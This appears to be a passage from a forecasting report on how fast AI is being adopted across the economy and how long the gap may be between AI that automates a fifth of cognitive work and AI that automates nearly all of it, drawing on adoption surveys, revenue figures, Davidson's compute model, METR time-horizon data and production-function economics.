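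The most detailed evidence on depth comes from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by the survey team behind the 45 per cent figure. It asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupations they performed, and which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3 per cent of tasks were ones where most of the workers performing them used AI, and that share did not exceed 70 per cent for any task. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different things.

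Hours of use are becoming a worse measure of how deeply people use AI as it works more independently. If a programmer spends ten minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works all night, this measure counts only the ten minutes. Appel and colleagues found signs of this shift in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The share in which users handed over a complete task, with little back-and-forth, rose from 27 to 39 per cent in eight months. Among businesses that connected Claude directly to their own software, 77 per cent of uses followed an automation pattern. A survey that asks only about hours could therefore show shallow use even as AI takes over more work.

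### What revenue adds

Revenue from AI partly avoids this problem, because businesses that use more AI generally pay more. Suppose 1,000 employees at one firm use a free chatbot to polish an email once a month, while 20 engineers at another each use $2,000 of AI a month. The first firm has fifty times as many users, but only the second, which spends $480,000 a year on AI, depends on it for much of its work.

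Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put the rate at just over $65 billion at the end of July. Mills reported a rate of $50 billion for OpenAI in October, which brings the two companies' combined rate to about $131 billion, up from $105 billion in August. The combined rate is about 0.1 per cent of world output.

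A run rate is a projection, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). If the company earned a twelfth of its $81 billion run rate in each of the year's last three months, its 2026 revenue would be about $53 billion. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that the run rate reflects a surge in a single month and that Anthropic's filing warns of a possible sharp slowdown.

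Revenue can overstate usefulness if investors are paying part of the customers' bills. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion. That figure doesn't measure the subsidy, since a net loss can include accounting charges unrelated to serving customers, and Anthropic told investors it made an adjusted profit in the third quarter. Some revenue also comes through Anthropic's own suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell its models, and it has committed to pay them at least $269 billion for computing power. Sales through these partners may still reflect real demand, but they are harder to interpret than sales to a hospital or an insurer.

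Falling prices make revenue understate how fast AI is spreading. If the price of a piece of work falls by two-thirds and customers buy three times as much of it, AI does three times the work for the same revenue. Revenue also leaves out what people gain from free tools and from AI features built into software they already had.

Most importantly for judging broad usefulness, high total revenue can come from a few kinds of customer. Coding made up 36 per cent of the Claude conversations that Appel and colleagues sampled, far more than its share of human work. In Ramp's data, the information sector, which includes software, has had the highest adoption since 2023, while hotels and restaurants have the lowest of the industries listed. Revenue of $131 billion is good evidence that AI is valuable, but a breakdown by industry would better show whether it is broadly useful.

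### The case for the old pace

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish improving AI models from turning them into products and from the changes people must make to use those products well. A laboratory can improve a model within months, but the later steps depend on how fast people and institutions can change, and a better model doesn't necessarily speed them up.

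Safety rules are one reason for delay. Where a mistake could kill a patient or put someone in prison, organisations test a system slowly before relying on it, and the law often requires them to. The survey of tasks offers some support for this. From the tasks that medical secretaries and administrative assistants do, researchers would expect 61 per cent of them to use AI, but only 16.8 per cent do. Use is also lower than predicted in prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance, where privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter most.

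Firms also have to reorganise, as factories did before they gained much from electric motors. Appel and colleagues found that Claude needs the right background information to do complex work, and that some firms may have to modernise their data at considerable cost to provide it. McElheran, Yang and colleagues found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026) that 22.8 per cent of American manufacturing plants used some AI in 2021, and that plants with newer digital systems, such as cloud computing, were more likely to use it than those with older computers on site.

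Some of what an AI system needs to know isn't in any database. An experienced sales manager may know that one customer always pays late but is worth keeping, and that another accepted a higher price last year only because of a promise over the phone. Economists call this tacit knowledge. Someone has to notice that it matters and write it down, or the AI has to learn it on the job. Users have much to learn too. Workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks than newcomers do.

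A survey of AI researchers is weak evidence for an even longer delay. Sarma and colleagues report a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, and they attribute some of the difference to the time needed for deployment. The 2116 date is unreliable because the median was 2164 in a survey only a year earlier.

### The case for a faster pace

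Earlier technologies needed expensive equipment before anyone could use them. Electricity took over thirty years to reach farm households after it reached cities, because someone had to build lines to the farms. People can use AI by typing or speaking, through phones, computers and networks they already have. Appel and colleagues give this as a reason for its rapid adoption so far, and although they work for a company that sells AI, the point is hard to dispute.

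Improvements can also reach existing users quickly. A mill owner who wanted a better steam engine had to buy and install one, while a firm that already pays for AI can switch to a better model in an afternoon if its procedures still work. Businesses can also take up a new supplier quickly. In Ramp's index, OpenAI's share of paying businesses has levelled off since late 2025, while Anthropic's rose sharply in early 2026, making Anthropic the most widely used paid supplier.

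AI is also becoming cheaper to run. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a task that needs $1 of computing today would need less than 4 cents' worth in three years if hardware prices stayed the same. They may not, because demand from data centres has recently pushed up the price of memory chips and other components.

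Lower prices will make AI spread faster only where cost is the obstacle. They help a firm that wants to check ten million invoices, but not a hospital waiting for a regulator's approval. Among businesses that connected Claude to their software, the most common tasks tended to cost more than the less common ones, and Appel and colleagues found that usage was only weakly sensitive to price. The model's capabilities and the value of the task seemed to matter more.

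AI may also help firms adopt it. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI could work out how to use itself in new settings, as skilled workers did for earlier technologies. For example, an insurer could have an agent read its old claims, write software to connect its databases, test a new procedure on last year's cases and draft the instructions for staff. Peng estimates that software, data and reorganisation cost firms more than the computer hardware. AI that did much of that work would remove one of the main causes of the computer's long lag.

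An agent still can't give itself legal permission or make managers accept a plan that abolishes their departments. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strong for hospitals and courts, but weaker for work that people do on screens with few rules. About 71 per cent of special education teachers and 49 per cent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers already use AI, roughly twice the shares that common predictions gave. One explanation offered in the survey is that workers who can decide how to do their jobs often find uses that nobody predicted.

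AI will most likely spread through lightly regulated office work at the pace of the internet or faster, and elsewhere at roughly the pace of older technologies. This difference matters for the gap between broadly useful and transformative AI because a much stronger system could reach a software company within days of release, through connections the company already uses, while a hospital is still approving a model from years before.

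### Data that could settle the argument

The share of firms that use AI will soon be of little help in settling the disagreement, because both sides can accept that nearly every large firm will have some AI. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69 per cent of executives said their firms used AI, and 75 per cent expected their firms to use it within three years.

Repeating the survey of tasks would be more useful. If by 2028 a quarter of all tasks are ones for which most people who perform them use AI, up from under 3 per cent now, it will be hard to argue that AI is spreading at the old pace. If the figure is still below 10 per cent, ease of access will have mattered less than its advocates think. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, so forecasters should agree on them before the results come in.

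Regulated work would be a sharper test, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect rules and the consequences of errors to keep slowing AI adoption there even as models improve. Researchers could track the gap between predicted and actual AI use among medical secretaries, and compare it with the gap in jobs that require similar skills but don't involve sensitive records. If better models closed both gaps equally quickly, rules would matter less than the essay implies.

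To test whether AI helps firms adopt AI, economists need to know how much firms spend on consultants, data and staff time for each dollar of AI they buy. A steady fall in that amount among firms of similar size doing similar work would support the case for faster adoption. Economists could also compare people who started using AI in 2024 with people who started in 2026, and measure how many tasks each group used it for after six months. If the 2026 group used it for no more tasks than the 2024 group, despite having much better models, then the speed at which people learn would be what limits adoption.

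AI companies could help by publishing how much work their models do in each industry, along with their revenue. Prices change so fast that flat revenue could mean either that the market has stopped growing or that AI is doing three times as much work for the same money.

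## Estimating the gap from trends in AI capability

Even perfect adoption data would measure only how much work people give to AI. To estimate the capability gap, forecasters extrapolate either the resources that go into training AI or the length of the tasks it can complete. If recent trends continue, both methods give a gap of one to five years. Both depend on how much harder the last tasks are than the first, which nobody has been able to measure.

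### Davidson's model

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models AI progress as growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a developer trains this year's system with four times as much computing power as last year's, and its new algorithms need only a third as much computing power for the same result, effective compute has grown twelvefold. Davidson assumes that AI improves smoothly as effective compute grows.

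In simplified form, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the two ends. Davidson uses AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks by value and AI that could automate all of them, although people can reasonably dispute both ends.
2. Estimate how many times more effective compute the second AI needs than the first. Davidson's best guess is 10,000.
3. Project how fast effective compute will grow, and calculate how long a 10,000-fold increase takes.
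4. Shorten the result to allow for AI doing part of the research.

The full model combines the last two steps in a simulation where spending on chips and research rises as AI becomes more valuable, and each generation of AI takes over more of the work of improving the next. The simplified version leaves most of this out, but is simple enough to check with a calculator.

### Where the 10,000 comes from

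Nobody had built either AI, so Davidson had to rely on indirect evidence. Some of it suggests a much smaller gap. Human brains have about three times as many synapses, the connections between nerve cells, as chimpanzee brains. If chimpanzees could not have done even 20 per cent of human cognitive work had evolution shaped them for it, then a threefold increase in size was enough to get from under 20 per cent to 100. Developers usually increase training data in step with a system's size, so a system three times as large needs about ten times as much computing power to train, and on this evidence the gap is only tenfold.

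Differences among people support the same conclusion. People whose brains are 10 per cent larger score about five IQ points higher on average. Tripling brain size takes between eleven and twelve successive 10 per cent increases, which would add almost 60 points. But this estimate extends the correlation far beyond the range of human brain sizes, so it deserves little weight.

Davidson also suspects that automating part of a job may be nearly as hard as automating all of it. One person usually does the whole job with the full context in mind, and an AI that takes over a fifth of the tasks has to fit in with the rest. Firms can rearrange the work to make this easier, but that takes years. If AI improves too quickly for that, an AI good enough for part of the job may be almost good enough for all of it.

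Other evidence suggests a larger gap, because AI is much better at some tasks than others. People may already have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks done in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to automating everything. AI might similarly take over a fifth of today's tasks because it can memorise enormous amounts, never gets bored, and learns well where there are plenty of examples and answers are easy to check. These advantages may help little with the other four-fifths.

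Davidson's projections suggested that language models would master some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with about 10,000 times less training compute than others. He thought that tasks across the economy probably vary more than these tests do, so the true gap could be larger.

The figure of 10,000 therefore reflects a judgement about how to weigh a tenfold estimate against estimates of 10,000-fold or more. The brain comparisons assume that intelligence lies on a single scale, but AI's record since 2023 is evidence against that assumption. Systems that win olympiad medals still fall short of a paid professional on about five in six freelance projects. This suggests that the gap is at least as large as Davidson's guess.

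### Ten years or less than four

If effective compute grows *g*-fold each year, a *G*-fold increase takes log *G* ÷ log *g* years. The table shows the result for three sizes of gap, assuming no speed-up from AI doing research.

| Increase in effective compute | At 2.5-fold growth a year | At 12-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.5 years | 11 months |
| 10,000-fold | 10 years | 3.7 years |
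| 1,000,000-fold | 15 years | 5.6 years |

The slower rate is roughly what Davidson's original settings implied. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power used to train AI systems was growing at least fourfold a year and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold, which together give growth of about 12-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a common scale, found gains from algorithms higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

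Because the formula uses logarithms, even a large error in the size of the gap has a limited effect on the estimated time. At 12-fold growth, a gap a hundred times larger than Davidson's guess adds less than two years, while using the old growth rate instead of the new one adds more than six years.

### When AI does some of the research

Suppose AI does 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in AI research almost instantly, and the researchers move to the other 80 per cent. They then finish in 80 per cent of the time, so research goes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. If AI does 40 per cent, research goes 1.7 times as fast, and at 80 per cent, five times as fast. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up research far more than automating the first few.

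Davidson's own guesses are slightly higher, at 1.3 times for 20 per cent and 1.8 times for 40 per cent. One reason to go higher is that cheap AI can do the automated tasks far more often than people did, such as by running extra checks on every experiment. Davidson also expects AI research to be easier to automate than most work, so by the time AI could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks across the economy, he thinks it might do 20 to 40 per cent of those in AI research.

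In Davidson's simulations, this feedback shortens the gap by a factor of about 2.5. Applying that factor to the simple calculations would reduce ten years to four, and 3.7 years to about eighteen months. These figures are rough because the factor depends on the other settings in the simulation.

Whether the feedback can sustain itself depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Davidson's model assumes that doubling the inputs to research produces 1.25 doublings in the efficiency of algorithms. If AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, then each doubling of researchers leads to more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates. If the figure were 0.8, each round would add less than the one before, and the acceleration would fade.

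Several things could weaken the feedback. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's work, laboratories need time to adopt new systems, and tasks that AI can't do delay the rest. Developers might also slow down because of the risks.

### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson gave probabilities for the length of the gap, assuming that AGI (AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks) arrives by 2100. He stressed that the probabilities were still changing and not robust.

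| Length of gap | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, if AGI is easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The middle column shows the time between AI that could automate 20 per cent of AI research and AI that could automate all of it. This gap is longer because it starts earlier, before AI has done much to speed up its own development.

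The last column shows how much the estimate depends on the effective compute that AGI needs. It assumes 10³¹ calculations using 2020 algorithms, whereas Davidson's median was 10³⁶. If AGI is that easy to train, developers can reach it while they can still expand quickly, such as by using a larger share of the world's chips. A very large gap between the two ends is also less plausible in that case.

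Davidson found it hard to get a gap of more than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10³⁸ calculations. AI was already improving quickly in 2023, so a gap that long would mean that a decade of such progress was not enough to get from 20 per cent to 100 per cent.

### The 2025 update and what happened

In 2025 a contributor to the forum LessWrong updated Davidson's model with two changes. Using growth of about 12-fold a year moved the date of full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. Also lowering the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² calculations moved it to late 2028. Scenarios with different assumptions gave dates from the end of 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

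The lower requirement came from an estimate that the best AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1 to 100 per cent takes a million-fold increase in effective compute, so going from 2.5 per cent takes about a 200,000-fold increase. At 12-fold growth a year, that would take 4.9 years, until late 2029, even without help from AI. Using AI's performance in AI research to estimate the requirement for the whole economy may make full automation look closer than it is, because AI research is unusually well suited to automation.

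The update included predictions that we can now check.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Leading AI companies' revenue grows 3- to 10-fold during 2025 | OpenAI's annual rate rose from about $6 billion to $20 billion, and Anthropic's from about $1 billion to $9 billion |
| AI agents begin to work by the end of 2025 | They did, especially in programming |
| AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 | Probably correct, though nobody has measured this directly |
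| AI barely speeds up overall AI progress in 2026 and 2027 | Wrong so far, at least at Anthropic |
| In the aggressive scenario, AI can do all tasks by the end of 2026 | It can't |

The figure of 20 per cent now looks cautious for some kinds of research. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They also fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained system efficiently, so their average performance hides large differences between tasks.

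Apart from the aggressive scenario, the largest error was the prediction about the overall pace of progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

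Outsiders can't fully check this finding. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thought that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is clear only if unreleased systems are included, since someone looking only at public ones could argue for a single jump with no change in the trend.

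*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. By Davidson's rule of thumb, a similar speed-up goes with AI that can do 40 per cent of the tasks in AI research, and perhaps 20 per cent of those in the whole economy. If the estimate is right, the capability gap, as Davidson defines it, may be starting about now. But this is a chain of guesses, and Anthropic's staff know AI unusually well and their main work suits it.

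A doubled pace would also shorten the remaining time, from 3.7 years to less than two, if it applied to effective compute and stayed constant. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives nearly three years at the low end and about fifteen months at the high end.

Lifland and colleagues go further and project that the acceleration will increase. They now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will probably be able to replace a leading company's entire human research staff in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods include extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and adjusting their earlier model to fit METR's estimate.

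That earlier model performed badly. Less than three months before, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The forecasters were right to revise their forecasts, but they relied most heavily on METR's report. Several of their methods also use the same estimate, so agreement between those methods is weaker evidence than it appears.

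OpenAI's plans are less aggressive. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. It cautioned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

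### The case for a longer gap

Epoch AI's GATE model, also from 2025, combines growth in effective compute with a model of the whole economy. In the model, investors give up consumption today to pay for chips, and decide how much to spend based on the output they expect later. The modeled transition takes about a decade. This is compatible with Davidson's median of three years for the capability gap, because GATE also includes the time the economy needs to build and use the necessary equipment.

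Ege Erdil, who worked on GATE, disagrees more directly. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. He argues that AI still lacks important abilities, such as carrying out a plan over months and learning on the job as people do. Past advances of this size came with enormous increases in computing power, and developers can't keep multiplying their spending for long before it takes up an implausible share of the economy. Erdil also expects less from automated researchers than Davidson does, because research requires not only ideas but also experiments that need chips.

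METR's findings at Anthropic count somewhat against this last point. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis. The argument about spending remains strong, because the 2025 update itself assumed that computing power could grow at its recent pace only until about 2030, when the next generation of data centres would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

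### Time horizons

A second method measures the difficulty of the work that AI can do, without using effective compute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a measure called the time horizon. METR records how long skilled professionals take to complete software tasks, then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. It fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success.

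One way to write the curve is *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If *b* is 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a human just under seven hours.

A time horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

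*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest horizon of any public system at 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. If this trend continues, the time needed to reach a longer horizon is the number of doublings from 27 hours to that horizon, multiplied by 3.6 months.

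A time horizon of one work-month (about 167 hours) is 2.6 doublings away, and one work-year (about 2,000 hours) is 6.2 doublings away. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the source of the slower rates in the table. It gave an average doubling time of seven months since 2019 and a possible doubling time of four months for 2024.

| Doubling time | Horizon of a work-month | Horizon of a work-year |
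|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4 months | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 7 months | June 2028 | July 2030 |

These dates are for software tasks, and converting them into a capability gap requires another assumption. Suppose AI could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks when its horizon on all kinds of work reached eight hours, and nearly all of them when it reached a work-year. The second horizon is 250 times the first, or eight doublings, which would take 2.4 years at the current rate and 4.6 years at the old one. Both are close to the 3.7 years estimated from effective compute, but this agreement is only mildly reassuring because the two horizons are arbitrary.

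### How solid the trend is

The estimated rate of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, including on attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current growth rate an error that large would move every date in the table by only about four months.

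If METR's strongest programmers timed the hardest tasks, the chart would understate how fast horizons are growing, because those tasks would look shorter than they would be for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it doesn't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because the horizon had already passed half an hour by then.

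Forecasters have had mixed success with the trend. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Two months later, after a system scored about 12 hours, Cotra judged that forecast much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The forecast now looks close to the 27 hours that METR measured in November, although METR had changed the tasks in between. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, also found tenfold growth a year but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. By November the doubling time showed no sign of a slowdown.

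### Whether software stands for other work

METR's main tasks are unusually tidy. They come with clear instructions, a computer can check most of the results, and they require no knowledge of a project's history. METR likens the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's background knowledge. Real jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that are hard to score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests were used.

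METR found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten. At the current rate, horizons grow tenfold each year. If AI's horizon for some essential kind of work is a thousand times shorter, AI will reach the same horizon there three years later, and the illustrative gap will grow from 2.4 years to 5.4.

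That calculation assumes that the slower kinds of work improve as fast as software, which may not be true. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train AI by reinforcement learning in these fields because a computer can check whether an answer is right. Rewarding an AI for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

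METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems had to design new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that AI was improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but its time horizon on this sort of work is plainly not 27 hours.

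Tests in real workplaces give similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading systems on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, where AI should do comparatively well. None of the systems met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so if both horizons grew at the current rate, performance on real work would lag benchmark performance by eighteen months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October, which would mean the lag is getting longer.

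Naam's comparison also has problems. Employees may give agents tasks that nobody could complete, and these count as failures however good the agent is. Four months is also a short period for estimating growth, and Anthropic may be ahead of both companies. Even so, the slower growth is a serious challenge to the forecasts for 2027, because they expect AI to take over research inside AI companies first.

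A pilot experiment by METR shows that AI can speed up work it can't yet do alone. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Success was easy to measure on this task, so the benefit could be smaller where it is harder to judge.

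### Which assumptions matter most

The result depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. AI researchers can improve algorithms quickly, but adding chips requires factories, power stations and money. The table shows how long a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute takes if AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, from a threefold efficiency gain each year to a ninefold one, and if computing power stops growing.

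| | Computing power grows fourfold a year | Computing power stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve at the old pace | 3.7 years | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |

A halt in the growth of computing power would more than cancel a doubling in the pace of algorithmic progress. If successive leading systems used about the same amount of computing power, the assumption of fourfold growth would have failed, and the right-hand column would be the one to use, even if companies were still announcing better systems. Falling chip orders would give earlier warning.

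The size of the gap is harder to check because nobody regularly measures the share of all cognitive tasks that AI can do. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI has equal steps like those on a thermometer. A small rise in a benchmark score can go with a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Tracking a fixed, varied sample of real work is therefore better than tracking a general score.

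If AI needs 10,000 times more effective compute to go from doing 20 per cent of the sample to doing all of it, and progress is even, each tenfold increase should add 20 percentage points. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about eleven months. If each tenfold increase added only 5 points, the remaining 80 points would take sixteen of them, or nearly fifteen years. Progress may be uneven, so one disappointing year would not be enough to reject Davidson's figure, but two or three would.

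The shortest forecasts depend most on feedback from AI research. This feedback would be weaker than Davidson assumed if AI did a growing share of research work but capabilities improved no faster. Companies would see this first, since they know how much computing power, staff time and AI labour went into each system. Outsiders need assessments like METR's to continue, with fewer redactions. If Anthropic estimated the acceleration again in 2027 and it was still near 2, that would count against Lifland and colleagues, whose forecast requires it to keep growing.

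The assumption to watch in estimates based on time horizons is that AI's progress on other work will follow its progress on software. At the current rate, AI's time horizon on software tasks should reach a work-month around September 2027. If agents can do month-long software tasks and METR's staff still find none of their evaluations useful, the software trend will no longer be a good guide to when AI can do nearly all cognitive work.

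## Combining capability and adoption into an estimate

An estimate has to compare the capability gap with the adoption lag. If the gap is shorter, transformative systems will exist before intermediate ones have had their full economic effect. A longer gap will give the economy time to absorb the intermediate systems first, and economists will have data on their effects.

### Six combinations

Suppose that in year 0 AI becomes able to do a fifth of cognitive work, and that these systems will eventually raise national output by 10 per cent. Suppose also that this gain builds evenly over the adoption lag, which is the time it takes to reach the full 10 per cent. The table shows how much of the gain has appeared by the time AI can do nearly all cognitive work.

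| Capability gap | 7-year adoption lag | 30-year adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 4 years | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| 15 years | 10%, reached eight years earlier | 5% |

If the capability gap is one year, the adoption lag barely changes what an observer would see. Growth would be at most 1.4 percentage points above normal, which looks like an ordinary good year, and statisticians would still be revising the figures when the stronger systems arrived.

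The adoption lag matters most when the capability gap is four years. If firms adopt AI within seven years, growth in the United States rises from about 2 per cent to about 3.4 per cent and stays there. Most people would agree that AI had contributed, though they would still disagree about how long the boom could last when transformative systems appeared. If adoption takes thirty years, growth rises by only 0.3 percentage points. Programmers would be working quite differently by year 4, but an economist could still reasonably conclude from national output that AI had made no difference.

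A capability gap of fifteen years would mislead people in another way if adoption took seven. Growth would rise for seven years and then fall back to normal for eight, assuming nothing better went on sale. Many people would conclude that AI was an ordinary technology whose effect on growth had ended. If adoption took thirty years, they would instead see fifteen years of slightly higher growth, with half the effect still to come.

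These figures are simplified. Adoption usually starts slowly, so the effect after one year would probably be smaller than in the table. But AI would also keep improving during the gap, and the better systems would add to output.

Davidson estimated an 80 per cent chance that the capability gap is under ten years, if AGI arrives this century. On that estimate, transformative systems have at least an 80 per cent chance of arriving before adoption is complete if adoption takes thirty years, and roughly a two-in-three chance if it takes seven. Adoption times will vary this much within a single country, since a software company may reorganise in a few years and a hospital in a few decades.

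### Why very capable AI might raise output slowly

A hospital could use AI to read every scan and write every letter instantly, but it could still treat only as many patients as its nurses can wash, lift and feed. Economists call tasks like these bottlenecks or weak links. They represent them with a constant-elasticity production function, which for an economy with two equal groups of tasks is:

*Y* = (½ · *a*^*ρ* + ½ · *b*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

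Here *Y* is output, and *a* and *b* are the amounts of work done in the two groups. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other. If *σ* is one half, then *ρ* is −1 and the formula simplifies to *Y* = 2 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*).

At the start *a* and *b* are both 1, so output is 1. If AI then does the first group of tasks at unlimited speed, 1/*a* falls to zero and output doubles to 2. Most of that gain comes early. AI that is ten times as fast as people raises output to 1.82, and AI a hundred times as fast raises it to 1.98. If the people who used to do the automated tasks move to the others, *b* doubles and output doubles again to 4. The second doubling depends on people changing jobs, which may take much longer than installing software.

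Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive the general result that if people still have to do a fraction *f* of all tasks, output eventually rises by a factor of (1/*f*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)). The table shows how strongly this factor depends on the elasticity *σ*.

| Elasticity | Half of tasks automated, before workers move | Half automated, after workers move | 90% automated, after workers move |
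|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2-fold | 2.4-fold | 18-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 4-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold | 32-fold | 100,000-fold |

With an elasticity of 1 or more, output has no ceiling, because enough of the automated work can make up for any shortage of the rest. The largest numbers in the table are unrealistic, since AI would run out of chips and power long before reaching them. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI never adds more than nine times the work people already do on each task, output can rise at most tenfold.

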